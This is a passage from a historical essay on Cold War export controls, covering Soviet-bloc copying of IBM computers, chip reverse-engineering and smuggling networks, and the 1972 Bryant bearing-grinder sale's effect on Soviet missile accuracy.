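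### What the engineers copied and what they redesigned

An instruction set is the list of elementary operations a computer can perform, such as adding two numbers, with the code for each. A finished program is a sequence of these codes, so it can run on any machine that responds to every code in the same way, even if the circuits are different. The Ryad designers copied IBM's instruction set, its data formats and the interfaces through which the processor exchanged data with other equipment. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) judged that IBM's public and proprietary technical information had helped the designers more than studying IBM hardware had.

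Copying soon stopped working below the level of the instruction set. Most System/360 models carried out each instruction with a microprogram, a stored sequence of smaller steps that directs signals through that model's particular circuits. IBM had written its microprograms for hybrid circuits, an intermediate stage between separate transistors and integrated circuits. The Ryads used integrated circuits that ran at different speeds, so IBM's microprograms were practically useless on them. The designers of the small ES-1020 seem to have tried them anyway, which may be why the first machines failed. Bloc engineers then had to write their own microprograms, which produced the same results through different steps.

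They also had to design most of the hardware. The East German ES-1040 had circuit boards of nearly Western quality that did not match any known Western board. No Ryad had exactly the same arithmetic speed and storage as any IBM model. Software compatibility varied. An ES-1040 loaded an unmodified IBM operating system and ran application programs without trouble, but Hungarian specialists failed to run a System/360 program on an ES-1020.

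Even the operating systems, which the bloc translated from IBM's, took about as long to duplicate as IBM had taken to write them. Differences in hardware kept causing small problems, and young programmers found the work tedious. Few programmers had tested large software, a skill that is hard to learn from documents. They left the commands in English, so operators at some sites worked with a dictionary beside them.

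Davis and Goodman (1978), in *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers*, called Ryad "effectively a reverse engineering" of System/360. A year later Goodman preferred "functional duplication". He reserved "reverse engineering" for a copy so exact that its parts would fit the original, and said that no one had managed this with a major computer. His later term is more accurate, because the bloc's engineers copied what IBM's machines did but had to work out for themselves how to build machines that did the same.

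### The gap in each generation

| | Western machine | Soviet-bloc machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-program computers | EDSAC, 1949 | MESM, 1951 | 2 years |
| Transistor computers | Philco S-2000, 1958 | M-220, late 1964 | About 6 years |
| System/360 and Ryad I | Announced 1964, first machines 1965 | Announced December 1967, first deliveries early 1972 | 3 years between announcements, 7 between deliveries |
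| System/370 and Ryad II | First machines 1970–71 | Prototypes 1976, production from 1978–79 | About 8 years |

The Ryad programme went less well than its delivery dates suggest. The first small batch of ES-1020s went back to the Minsk plant for redesign within two months. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) judged the whole programme at least three years behind schedule. It inferred that Moscow had hoped to make 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975, and forecast output of only a few hundred. An ES-1030 cost about 900,000 rubles, nearly three times the price of the Minsk-32, an obsolete Soviet model that was still good enough for many customers. The Minsk plant therefore planned to treble its output of Minsk-32s.

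Ryad II also arrived incomplete. The most important feature it was meant to take from System/370 was virtual memory, which lets a program use disk storage almost as if it were main memory, but Soviet models shipped in late 1979 lacked it. IBM had moved to semiconductor main memories in 1971, and the CIA did not expect them in the Soviet models before late 1980. The agency also predicted that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s. That gap of some 15 years would be for machines in general use, so it is not directly comparable with the figures in the table.

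### Did copying hold the bloc back?

The CIA's analysts expected the Soviet lag to grow because a country that wants to stay compatible with IBM has to wait for IBM to finish a design before starting its own version. IBM was also moving parts of its operating systems into proprietary microprograms, which outsiders could not simply read, and the Soviets had failed to obtain a blanket licence for its virtual-memory software.

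In *Minding the Gap*, a master's thesis on export controls in the 1960s, Cappiello (2010) argues that the Soviet government diverted money from its own computer research to foreign models in 1967, within months of an American decision to allow licences for simple computer production lines in Eastern Europe. In her view, the shift made Soviet progress dependent on an adversary and helped to widen the gap. She quotes Mikhail Sulim, a former deputy minister of the radio industry, as saying that "of the two possible paths of development, we chose the wrong one".

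The chronology fits this argument poorly. Dorodnitsyn's commission chose IBM's design in January 1967, assuming the embargo would continue, and another ministry had begun work in 1966–67 on a separate family that used the System/360 instruction set. Looser American rules may have encouraged the policy, but they can hardly have started it. Sulim's regret is also awkward evidence for the argument, because in 1969 he supported Rameev's proposal to follow ICL and Siemens, so the path he regretted not taking may have been another Western one. Native work also continued. Goodman noted that Ryad equipment took up only a fraction of the Soviet Union's known capacity for making computers.

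The gap had already grown from two years to about six before the copying began, and it grew more slowly afterwards. This does not prove that copying helped, since a native computer family might have done better than the Ural-10 series did. But Japanese companies also adopted IBM's architecture, and Goodman considered them the most successful at it. A country could therefore follow IBM without falling further behind if its factories could produce good hardware quickly.

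The argument for copying is that it gave the bloc access to software on which IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars and tens of thousands of man-years. Export controls could do little to keep this software from the bloc, because IBM had thousands of customers around the world, much of the documentation was public, and bloc countries that had legally bought small System/360 machines could join SHARE, the main club in which IBM users exchanged programs. Levin wrote that nobody in the Soviet Union was then seriously trying to create comparable system software.

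The bloc got less out of this library than its planners had hoped. By the late 1970s Ryads arrived with little more than half the planned memory, there were too few people to adapt the programs, and some of the programs did not suit a planned economy. The Soviet airline Aeroflot and the travel agency Intourist acquired large Western software systems, so export controls do not explain why the CIA saw little sign that Soviet programmers were applying what they could have learned from them. Przhijalkovskiy blamed part of the hardware's high cost on the Defence Ministry, whose inspectors supervised the development of every Soviet model although the military bought no more than 20 percent of the output.

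Copying was still probably the best choice available in 1967. By 1979 the bloc had several thousand Ryads in operation, with disks, printers and operating systems that most Soviet users had never had.

### The 1974 rules for selling computers

The White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974) relaxed restrictions on selling finished computers to the bloc but kept most restrictions on teaching it to make them. It measured computers by their processing data rate, the number of bits they could process per second. President Nixon raised the limit for sales under a simplified procedure from 8 million bits per second to 32 million. Officials would review anything faster case by case and approve it only for "demonstrably peaceful applications".

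Multiplying a computer's word length by the number of additions it could perform per second gives a crude idea of where the limit lay. This gives about 25 million bits per second for IBM's 360/65, 40 million for the 360/75 and about 45 million for the BESM-6. The simplified procedure thus covered machines up to the upper middle of the 360 line, which was already ten years old. It excluded processors as fast as the BESM-6, which Soviet engineers had designed themselves in the 1960s.

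Under the simplified procedure, CoCom would approve a sale automatically after 28 days if the exporting government vouched for the buyer and the declared use, and the buyer signed a promise of peaceful use. The buyer also had to report any significant change and give the seller's representatives free access to the computer. The representatives would visit every month, or every quarter for smaller machines, to check that the computer had not moved and was still doing the approved work, and would then report to the licensing authorities. The procedure also set limits on the rest of the system, including a maximum main memory of 4.72 million bits, or about 590 kilobytes.

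Monthly visits were a reasonable way to check whether someone had moved a room-sized machine. They were less useful for checking what the machine had calculated between visits, because the inspectors relied partly on the buyer's account of how it used the machine. The White House seems to have had doubts too, since the same memorandum ordered a study of which safeguards were effective and affordable.

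### Disk stores

The 1974 decision also freed electromechanical peripherals from control, along with the technology specific to them. Western firms could teach the bloc to make the drive mechanism of a magnetic disk drive, but not the magnetic heads, the servos or the magnetic surfaces of the disks. A year earlier, the US government had refused to let a company export two plants, one for magnetic tape and one for disk packs, worth nearly $50 million.

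This was a well-chosen target because every Ryad installation needed disks. The CIA calculated that 3,000 small Ryads a year would require 10,000 disk units, while Soviet output in 1972 was negligible. Some manufacturing equipment arrived from Japan and France, and Bulgaria became the bloc's disk specialist, although its computer industry had been the weakest of the original partners'. But Goodman, McHenry and Wolcott (1989) reported in *Scientific Computing in the Soviet Union* that Soviet scientists were still short of large, reliable disk stores.

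The West deliberately withheld large disk stores, and the shortage of them lasted more than fifteen years, which is fairly good evidence that the controls contributed. There were other causes too, since the same scientists also ran short of printer paper, which was not a strategic export, and waited a long time for spare parts. *The Impact of U.S. Export Controls on the Soviet Computer Industry* covers large disk stores, large scientific computers, microelectronic components, ferrite-core memory and software, a set chosen to cover a wide range in how well export controls could work. Software and disks are near opposite ends of that range because the bloc could copy an IBM program from any of thousands of users, but having a disk drive was not enough to learn how to manufacture its magnetic surfaces.

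### What Soviet scientists used instead of Western supercomputers

The BESM-6 was about as fast as the American firm Control Data's CDC 3600, but much less powerful than its CDC 6600 of 1963–64. The BESM-6 also had slow memory and unreliable peripherals, so Soviet organisations had good reason to want Western machines. In the late 1970s they tried to buy a Cyber 76, a later Control Data supercomputer. President Carter at first favoured the sale but then reconsidered, and the Commerce Department refused the licence, a decision Time magazine called sound.

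Lebedev's institute did not begin extended production of another openly announced large scientific computer until 1979. Goodman and colleagues attributed the delay to changes of leadership and to over-ambitious designs that were hard to mass-produce. The table gives their figures for the main machines. Peak speeds overstate the speeds users got, particularly on computers with many processors, because few programs could keep all the processors busy.

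| Computer | Introduced | Peak speed (million instructions per second) | Numbers and limitations |
|---|---|---|---|
| BESM-6 | 1964 | 1 | About 200 built by 1977 |
| M-10 | 1979 | 5 | Little news of it after its designer died in 1983 |
| El'brus-1 | 1979 | 12 | Perhaps 10 to 50 in use |
| El'brus-2 | Not given | 125 | Perhaps 3 or 4 in use |
| PS-2000 | 1983 | 200 | Short word length, difficult to program |

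The El'brus designers also followed a Western model, the large computers of the American company Burroughs, but users had little confidence in the resulting machines. The PS-2000, the fastest Soviet system in series production, had up to 64 processing elements that all performed the same instruction on different data. Geologists found this arrangement useful, but it does not suit every problem. Bulgaria's IZOT 1703 instead attached up to ten specialised arithmetic units to a Ryad mainframe. Its makers had reportedly built more than 30.

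None of these machines displaced the BESM-6. Soviet scientific computing still relied mainly on it in 1989, 25 years after its introduction, partly because it had a large stock of programs and people who knew how to repair it. The institute even built an El'brus processor that could run BESM-6 software. The more powerful CDC 6600 was at least as old as the BESM-6, so the computers most Soviet scientists used were about 25 years behind Western ones. The best Soviet prototypes were much closer to the West's. Much of the industry's output was secret, so the armed forces may have had better computers than civilian scientists.

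### Why denial worked better for the largest machines

An IBM-compatible computer was useful mainly for the software it could run. Slow circuits made it less useful, but the programs still worked. People buy a supercomputer for its speed, which comes from its components, wiring, cooling and memory, and copying an instruction set provides none of these.

The ES-1050 shows how hard it was to supply the largest Ryads with suitable chips. Its designers used emitter-coupled logic, a very fast type of circuit, probably because Soviet factories could not make the more common type run at the required speed. The chips ran extremely hot, and some machines barely worked or stood idle for long periods after installation. According to the CIA, the ES-1050 was much slower than any American computer with the same type of circuit. Its circuit boards also had 12 layers, while American designers seldom used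 more than four for a similar number of components. The CIA's analysts suspected that Soviet engineers had read enthusiastic Western articles about multilayer boards but missed that American designers were losing interest because so many of the boards came out faulty.

The organisation of Soviet research made such problems worse. The Academy of Sciences designed most of the high-speed computers but had no factories. The industrial ministries that built them often had to rework large parts of a design first, and they relied on other ministries for chips and materials. The Academy could not order any of these ministries to deliver.

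Smuggling was also less promising for supercomputers than for IBM mainframes. There were tens of thousands of the mainframes, and Goodman noted that the Soviets had illegally obtained complete systems. The largest scientific computers came from very few manufacturers, each sale was big enough for senior officials to examine, and a machine missing from its registered site would have been hard to keep running without the maker's engineers and spare parts. A few smuggled machines would also not have replaced 200 BESM-6s.

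It is harder to say how many the Soviets would have bought if the West had let them. Time pointed out that Moscow lacked the hard currency for large-scale purchases. The CIA forecast in 1973 that the Soviets would buy Western computers only for high-priority work, but that these would be large, expensive machines, worth several hundred million dollars in total over three or four years. Orders on that scale would have significantly helped the institutes still using the BESM-6. The controls therefore probably deprived Soviet science of a good deal of computing power, mainly because Soviet industry could not replace what the West withheld.

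This advantage depended on high-speed computing remaining rare. By 1991 an American law on high-performance computing, quoted in *High-Performance Computing*, put scientific workstations in the same category as supercomputers. A workstation was a small machine for a single user, and licensing officials could not inspect each one every month.

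## Semiconductors: copied chips and smuggled equipment

Workstations became possible because manufacturers kept fitting more transistors onto an integrated circuit, or chip, a single piece of silicon that holds the transistors and their wiring. Soviet engineers copied many Western chips, and Soviet buyers obtained thousands of the machines used to make them. Even with the designs and much of the factory equipment, the Soviet Union trailed the West by years.

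### Zelenograd

In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev approved a centre for microelectronics at Zelenograd, a new town outside Moscow. Two of the engineers who had persuaded him, Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, were Americans who had belonged to Julius Rosenberg's spy ring and fled to the Soviet bloc in 1950. By the early 1960s they were running a design bureau in Leningrad under the names Iosif Berg and Filipp Staros. Sarant helped direct the Zelenograd centre at first, but lost that post soon after Khrushchev fell from power in 1964.

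In *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, Galeev and Sastry credit Barr and Sarant with rare technological breakthroughs, and treat them as exceptions in a country that had little access to American engineers' tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn on the job and seldom write down. The two men could bring their American training and their experience of designing electronics, but not a method of making integrated circuits, which were invented after they left the United States.

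Asia Times attributes part of Zelenograd's later trouble to anti-Jewish purges, which also affected other defence industries, universities and research institutes. It calls the loss of many of the centre's creative staff, particularly Barr, a significant setback. If so, some of the lag came from Soviet policy rather than export controls.

The Soviet semiconductor industry relied heavily on copying. The 1985 white paper from the Office of the Secretary of Defense states that most Soviet integrated circuits could be traced to a Western original. Some were direct copies of the Texas Instruments 5400/7400 family, simple logic chips that engineers combine into larger circuits. Texas Instruments introduced the family in 1964, and the Soviets were using copies in missiles and other weapons by the mid-1970s. A later example was the KR580IK80A, a modified version of Intel's 8080A microprocessor. The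 Soviets kept "80A" in the name to show which American part it matched.

Soviet procedure encouraged copying. Officials compared every major project with the best Western technology before approving it, and state standards required further comparisons with foreign products as the design progressed. An engineer who reproduced a Western chip could point to the original at each review to show that the design worked, while an engineer with a new design had no such evidence and the design might fail.

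### How to copy a chip

Suppose that a Soviet team wants to copy a microprocessor like the 8080A, which has a few thousand transistors.

1. The team obtains some samples. This is easy, because chips are small and widely sold. By the mid-1980s trading companies may have been shipping as many as 100 million American and Japanese chips a year to the Soviet bloc. Most were for direct use in equipment, but any of them could also serve as a sample.
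2. Engineers open the package, usually with acid, and expose the silicon. This may ruin the chip, so they need several.
3. They photograph the chip through a microscope. It consists of several patterned layers, with transistors at the bottom and metal wiring above. The engineers photograph the top layer, etch it away, photograph the one beneath, and continue down to the silicon.
4. They trace the wires from one photograph to the next and redraw the circuit. They compare its behaviour with that of a working sample, for which a tester such as the Fairchild/Xincom machine is useful. From the corrected drawings they make masks, the stencils that a factory uses to print each layer.
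5. They look for a process that will make the chip. The photographs show the shape of each layer but not the furnace temperatures, the gas mixtures or the order of every cleaning step. The team has to find these by experiment, and the process must also give a usable yield, which is the share of finished chips that work.

The last step is difficult because a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. If fatal flaws occur at random, the yield is roughly e^(−DA), where D is the number of fatal flaws per square centimetre and A is the chip's area in square centimetres. The table shows the yields for two chip sizes and two invented flaw rates.

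| Fatal flaws per square centimetre | Chip of 0.25 square centimetres | Chip of 1 square centimetre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 percent | 14 percent |
| 6 | 22 percent | 0.25 percent |

Rising density increases the flaw rate even if the factory stays as clean, because a speck that used to be harmless can cut a narrower wire or join two together. Manufacturers were also making chips larger, which made each one more likely to contain a flaw. A factory that got a reasonable yield from an early microprocessor might therefore get almost no working copies of a later one, even though its engineers had photographed and redrawn both equally well.

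The 1987 National Academies panel gave high-density chips as an example of a product that was generally unproductive to copy. It believed the ability to copy a device depended more on the quality of the manufacturing process and the industry behind it than on the device's visible features. The panel acknowledged that taking a chip apart could show what it did, help engineers design countermeasures, or confirm that an approach had worked in the West, but it thought these benefits mattered mainly for purely military items.

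The Pentagon's analysts had expected much the same two years earlier. They wrote that to copy the next generation of American and Japanese chips, the Soviets would have to trace hundreds of thousands of connections, understand how they fitted together, and master more complex processing. Each copy would take longer, so the overall gap would widen. Computers could help with the tracing but could not supply the missing details of the process. This warning was about future chips. The Soviets were already using Western equipment to make copies of sophisticated Western chips for their latest weapons.

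### Buying the production line

The Soviet programme for bulk purchases concentrated on this equipment. Chipmaking machines and computers accounted for nearly half of the diversions that Western governments detected. The white paper lists some of the machines the Soviets acquired illegally in two consecutive years in the early 1970s.

| Machine | Use | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|---|
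| Crystal puller | Draws a single crystal of silicon out of a melt | 30 | 24 |
| Diffusion furnace | Bakes controlled impurities into the silicon | 99 | 64 |
| Mask aligner | Lines up each mask with the layers already printed | 10 | Not listed |
| Pattern generator | Draws the pattern for a mask | Not listed | 3 |
| Photorepeater | Repeats that pattern across the mask | Not listed | 3 |
| Epitaxial reactor | Grows a thin crystal layer on the silicon | Not listed | 3 |
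| Circuit tester | Checks whether the circuits work | 3 | 1 |

This is only a partial list, but it shows that the Soviets were equipping whole factories, since a design bureau would not need 99 furnaces to study how one worked. Over about ten years the Soviets obtained more than 2,500 major machines, covering every stage from preparing the silicon to packaging the chips. That total overstates the amount of smuggling because it includes machines that were not under export control. The Soviets put many of the machines into a large set of new buildings for military microelectronics.

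The Soviets could also combine copying with bulk purchase. They acquired one complete set of equipment for making printed circuit boards, the boards on which chips are mounted, and copied it for 11 assembly lines in the missile, radar and armour industries. The Bucy task force had feared that keystone equipment would be used in this way. But circuit boards are much simpler than chips, so the case does not show that the Soviets could have copied a chip line as easily.

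Before 1980 the Soviets legally bought hundreds of tons of the very pure silicon used to make chips, mainly from the United States, West Germany and Japan. After Western governments restricted sales, the Soviets kept getting it through smugglers. The white paper does not give the later quantities, so it is impossible to say how much the restriction reduced the supply. Smuggling a bulk material year after year is harder than smuggling one machine. A control can also do damage by raising the price or interrupting deliveries, even if some of the material arrives.

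### Bruchhausen's companies

Between 1977 and 1980 Werner Bruchhausen, a West German businessman, used a group of companies in California to buy American chipmaking equipment and send it through Western Europe to the Soviet bloc. The sales looked domestic to the manufacturers. Domestic sales needed no export licence, so licensing officials had no occasion to examine the buyer, and the first chance to stop the equipment came when it left the country.

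The network operated for about three years, so much of what it bought probably reached the Soviets. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that firms based in the United States and West Germany helped the Soviets build their most advanced chip factory. It does not name the firms, but the description fits Bruchhausen's. The white paper states that single diversion operations may have supplied entire design and production lines. A complete line would be a more serious loss than a few samples, because its machines already work together.

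Galeev and Sastry write that Bruchhausen's smuggling and the 1983 diversion of VAX computers both "directly boosted Soviet missile and aerospace design". The claim is plausible for Bruchhausen's smuggling, since Soviet weapons used chips made on Western equipment, but Galeev and Sastry do not trace any of his machines to a particular weapon. It is less convincing for the VAX computers, because customs officers seized much of that shipment.

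### Richard Mueller and the seven VAX computers

Richard Mueller, another West German, had been moving controlled technology to the Soviet bloc since the early 1970s. By 1978 he was selling almost exclusively to Soviet trade officials, some of whom were intelligence officers, and he met them in Moscow. At one time he had more than 75 companies in Austria, France, Switzerland, Britain, the United States and West Germany. According to the white paper, he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars between 1978 and 1983.

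Mueller was a contract diverter, a trader whom the Soviets hired for particular deliveries. Diverters and Soviet officials usually agreed on the order in Moscow, where Western police could not watch them. The Soviets deposited a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay once the seller met the terms, and the diverter then chose the front companies, the route and the warehouses. If customs officers found the goods, the diverter faced prosecution while the Soviet officials stayed out of reach. Some diverters also arranged for specialists to install, test and service the equipment, so a Soviet factory that bought from them could get some of the help an ordinary customer received, though probably less than the manufacturer's own engineers would have given.

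In late 1983 Mueller tried to deliver seven large VAX computers, made by the American company Digital Equipment Corporation, and related hardware and software. The VAX was a "super minicomputer", much less powerful than the Control Data machines that Soviet scientists had wanted, although Galeev and Sastry call it a supercomputer. The Soviets valued it for computer-aided design, in which engineers draw and check a chip's circuits on a computer. This would have helped with the tracing and redrawing that became laborious as chips grew denser.

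Mueller's front companies in South Africa and West Germany bought the equipment in the United States, and West German and Swedish authorities seized much of it on its way east. The Insider's *Stealing for the Soviet Union* almost certainly describes the same operation, though it doesn't name Mueller. It reports that the seller shipped American computer parts to a private firm in South Africa, and that customs officers stopped 50 tons of them in Hamburg in 1983 and another 100 tons in the Swedish port of Helsingborg ten days later. The Insider describes the Hamburg shipment as components for one computer, but 150 tons is far too much for that, so the two shipments probably also contained most of the related hardware.

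Some of the equipment reached the Soviet Union, according to the National Academies panel, which did not say whether this included a complete computer. So the seizure was a partial success. It came after Mueller had been making deliveries for years, and it depended on Sweden, which was not a member of CoCom.

Computers that reached the Soviet Union did not necessarily go where they would be most useful. Galeev and Sastry report from Soviet archives that a truck factory, military plants, Intourist and the Soviet Olympic Committee all tried to get the same IBM computer. Ministries often bid against each other or asked several intelligence services for the same machine. Smuggling already made computers expensive, and this competition raised the price further.

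### Estimates of the gap

Estimates of the Soviet lag in microelectronics range from two to twelve years, but they date from different years and do not all measure the same thing.

| Source | Date of the estimate | Subject | Years behind | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maurice Mountain | 1978 | American lead in electronics to which controls contributed | 2 to 5 | Judgement of the official who directed the Pentagon's export controls |
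| Office of the Secretary of Defense | 1985, looking back to the mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10 to 12, falling to 4 to 6 | Intelligence assessment, with no list of the chips compared |
| National Academies | 1987 | Most dual-use technologies | 5 to 10 on average | Panel's judgement after reviewing intelligence |
| Asia Times | Late 1980s | Electronics | 7 to 10 | Retrospective account, with no method given |

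Mountain's figure, which *Hard Then, Harder Now* cites, seems to conflict with the Pentagon's. If the gap narrowed steadily from about 11 years in 1975 to about 5 in 1985, it would have been around 9 years in 1978, two to four times Mountain's estimate. The easiest explanation is that he was estimating only the part of the lead that controls had created. If so, controls accounted for between about a fifth and a little over half of the gap. This is a rough calculation, and Mountain was judging a policy he was responsible for.

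The Pentagon's two figures imply that Soviet industry covered 16 years of Western development in a decade, cutting its lag from 11 years to 5. The white paper attributes the narrowing largely to diverted equipment. This is possible, because a factory that replaces old machines with new Western ones can skip several stages at once. But the estimate also suited officials who wanted stricter controls.

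CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* put Soviet magnetic disk systems about a decade behind American ones in the mid-1980s, when the Pentagon estimated a lag of only 4 to 6 years in microelectronics. The Soviets had bought complete chip production lines, while the West had withheld the methods of making disk heads and surfaces. The difference also gives some support to the view that production equipment mattered, although the estimates might have differed anyway because the two agencies used different methods.

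Others besides the National Academies panel doubted that the Soviets were catching up. *The Soviet Lag in High-Tech Defense* (Gannes, 1985), an article in Fortune, reported that the Soviet Union was "in danger of falling further behind" in microelectronics. The later figure from Asia Times is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's. If the midpoint of each range is right, the gap was 5 years in 1985 and 8.5 years in 1989, so Soviet industry advanced by only half a year in four years. More likely, one estimate covered the best Soviet chips and the other covered ordinary production, or the Pentagon's figure was too low.

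The Soviet lag in military technology also varied widely by field. A secret 1983 estimate, preserved in the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, put the technology available for future Soviet weapons about five years behind the West in general but up to 15 years behind the United States in some important areas of computing.

None of these estimates shows how much of the Soviet lag was due to export controls. The Pentagon's analysts blamed continued Soviet dependence on Western innovation mainly on weak incentives, rigid bureaucracy, secrecy and isolation from the West. Controls added to that isolation by keeping the suppliers' engineers away from Soviet factories, and they probably lengthened the lag.

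### How a copier improves and stays behind

People who study export controls still commonly measure success in years of lead. *Sensitive Technology Export Controls Toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023), for example, treats preserving American lead time as a top concern. For chips, a lead in years can be converted into a difference in density.

Suppose that the number of transistors on a leading chip doubles every two years, a version of Moore's law. A copier eight years behind is four doublings behind, so the leader's chips have 16 times as many transistors. If the leader makes chips with 64,000 transistors, the copier makes chips with 4,000. Ten years later, after five more doublings, the leader's chips have about 2 million and the copier's have 128,000. The copier's chips have 32 times as many transistors as before, but the gap is still eight years and the ratio is still 16 to 1.

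To close the gap, the copier has to improve faster than the leader. If it doubled its chip density every 18 months while the leader continued to take two years, it would need 24 years to catch up. Buying a modern production line can reduce the lag much more quickly, but once the line is running at its best, the lag grows again unless the copier improves the line or buys another.

Copying also takes time, which sets a minimum lag. A team that needs four years to copy a chip after it goes on sale will always be at least four years behind on that type of chip, however many samples it obtains. If more complex chips then take six years to copy, the ratio grows from 4:1 to 8:1, even though each Soviet copy is better than the last. This is how the Pentagon's analysts could report rapid Soviet progress and still expect the gap to widen.

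Chris Miller takes this argument furthest in *Chip War*. As *Hard Then, Harder Now* summarises it, the Soviets' strategy of copying American chips "condemned them to backwardness", because Western technology had jumped ahead by the time they had reproduced a design and equipped a plant to make it. Miller is right that a country which only copies cannot take the lead. He is less persuasive if he means that copying caused most of the lag. Designing their own chips would have freed Soviet engineers from waiting for an American chip to appear, but they would still have needed clean factories, pure materials and a process with a good yield, which they found hardest to obtain or reproduce.

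## Machines and factories sold legally during détente

Smugglers could deliver a chipmaking machine, but seldom all the help its maker gave ordinary customers. During détente, the easing of East–West tension in the 1970s, Western governments licensed sales they had refused for years, so Soviet industry could buy both the machines and the help. These sales are the closest thing to a test of whether Soviet industry caught up when controls relaxed, although governments chose which sales to allow.

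### Bryant's bearing grinders

A ballistic missile's guidance system uses gyroscopes, spinning rotors that hold their direction and provide a fixed reference while the missile turns. If a rotor's bearings are slightly out of round or drag unevenly, the rotor drifts, and the guidance system corrects for a turn that the missile has not made. If the missile's course is off by just 0.006 degrees when its engines stop, it will land about 600 metres to one side of a target 10,000 kilometres away.

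The bearings are mostly 10 to 20 millimetres across. According to *Loza. Brief summary of the plant and workers settlement history*, published by OK-Loza, the successor to the main Soviet plant for gyroscope bearings, they had to run at 24,000 to 60,000 revolutions per minute for several thousand hours on a single greasing. The balls roll in grooves cut into two steel rings, called races, and a bearing grinder gives those grooves their final shape and finish. A dealer's listing in Surplus Record claims that a related model from Bryant Grinder, an American machine-tool company, achieved accuracies of "millionths", presumably of an inch, in less than half the time many other machines needed. This is a sales claim, but it shows that buyers wanted speed as well as precision.

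In 1972 the US government allowed Bryant to sell its Centalign-B grinders to the Soviet Union. *Exporting U.S. Technology*, a column on the website of the conservative campaigner Phyllis Schlafly, reports that the Soviets eventually imported 164 of them. They paid about $20 million, or some $120,000 per machine. The sale was very large for keystone equipment, enough to equip whole factories.

*Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), a review by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, gives the licensing history. It does not name the company, but the equipment and the date match Bryant's sale. In 1961 the Commerce Department revoked licences for similar machines. In 1972 the interagency committee on licensing unanimously recommended another refusal, and its advice reached the White House just before President Nixon visited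 Moscow. After he returned, officials reopened the case on the grounds that the Soviets could buy comparable machines elsewhere. Commerce sent a technician to a Swiss bearing factory, where he watched American and Swiss grinders working side by side and judged them equivalent. The Pentagon then withdrew its objection, and the approval came four months after the committee had recommended refusal.

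Under Nixon's trade policy, if an export would contribute significantly to Soviet military hardware, officials were supposed to ignore whether the Soviets could buy similar goods elsewhere. The officials who reviewed the grinder sale knew it would probably make such a contribution, since they expected the machines to relieve a military shortage of precision bearings. The Pentagon also never considered whether the Swiss might agree to stop selling their own grinders.

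### Did the grinders make Soviet missiles more accurate?

CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Projected Soviet Technological Needs* said that the accuracy of missile guidance depended largely on the quality of its bearings. *Hard Then, Harder Now* judges that the Bryant machines "likely" helped the Soviets improve their guidance systems. Some critics of the sale went much further, claiming that the best Soviet missile had missed by three miles or more before the sale and that the SS-18 could now land within 500 feet of its target.

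Soviet records do not support those numbers. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig 2008) reconstructs the accuracy of Soviet missiles from documents in Vitalii Kataev's papers at the Hoover Institution. The table gives accuracy as the radius of a circle within which half the warheads would fall.

| Missiles | Development began | Entered service | Accuracy (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UR-100K, single warhead | 1969 | 1971 | 0.96 |
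| First missiles with independently targeted warheads, including the R-36M (SS-18) | 1969–70 | 1974–75 | 0.65–0.7 |
| Improved versions of the same missiles | 1976 | 1979 | 0.35–0.43 |
| R-36M2, a later SS-18 | 1983 | 1988 | 0.22 |

A missile already in service before the sale was accurate to within a kilometre, not three miles. Even the version of the SS-18 that entered service in 1988 was less accurate than the 500 feet (about 150 metres) that critics attributed to its predecessors. American intelligence had also overestimated Soviet accuracy, though by less. It estimated the accuracy of the 1979 missiles at 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners, working from flight tests, put it at 350 to 400.

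The grinders cannot explain why anyone expected the first Soviet missiles with independently targeted warheads to work, because designers began those missiles two or three years before the sale. The timing fits the improved versions better. Their development began in 1976, when the grinders could have been in use for some time, and the SS-18's error fell by almost half, from 0.7 to 0.37 kilometres. But the next version, more than 15 years after the sale, cut the error by another 40 percent, so the improvement after the purchase was not the only large one. According to Podvig's Russian sources, most of the changes in the 1979 missiles were to the guidance system and to the post-boost vehicle, the stage that releases the warheads. The guidance changes may have included better bearings, but they may also have included better instruments, electronics or calculations.

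The Soviets could also make such bearings before 1972. Stalin ordered the Loza plant built in 1949 because ordinary bearing factories could not meet missile designers' needs. The plant produced its first bearings in 1952, supplied bearings for the first Soviet intercontinental missiles and was making 38,000 a year by 1965. In the 1950s it met its accuracy requirements by picking out the best components, apparently only 10 to 20 percent of those it made. A more precise grinder would raise that share, which is probably how Bryant's machines helped most. They would have let the Soviets make more bearings, at a lower cost, of a quality their best plant could already achieve.

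That fits the officials' expectation that the sale would relieve a shortage. It is less clear that the shortage was holding up missiles. By 1979 the Soviets had deployed almost 500 missiles with independently targeted warheads. Assuming 50 precision bearings per missile, they would have needed about 25,000, fewer than Loza produced in 1965 alone. But satellites and other military equipment used the same kinds of bearing, and only some of that output would have met the strictest requirements.

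OK-Loza's achievements were not purely Soviet, because the plant had bought expensive imported equipment in its early years. In the early 1970s it opened a large new building with "state-of-the-art equipment" and began making bearings accurate to within half a micron. The company does not say who made that equipment, but the date is close enough to the Bryant sale that some of the 164 grinders could have gone there.

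The availability of Swiss grinders is a reasonable objection to the claim that an American refusal would have denied the Soviets anything. MD+DI's *Bryant Grinder Celebrates 100th Anniversary* dates Bryant's Centalign design to the 1950s, so it was not new either. But a Swiss machine that performed as well in one factory does not prove that Swiss companies would have supplied 164 machines. The company seeking the licence and officials of the machine-tool industry association also told the government that the Swiss and American machines were comparable, but both had an interest in the sale. The grinders probably helped Soviet guidance, mainly by making good bearings easier to produce, but the claim that they transformed missile accuracy conflicts with the Soviet figures.

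### The Kama River truck plant

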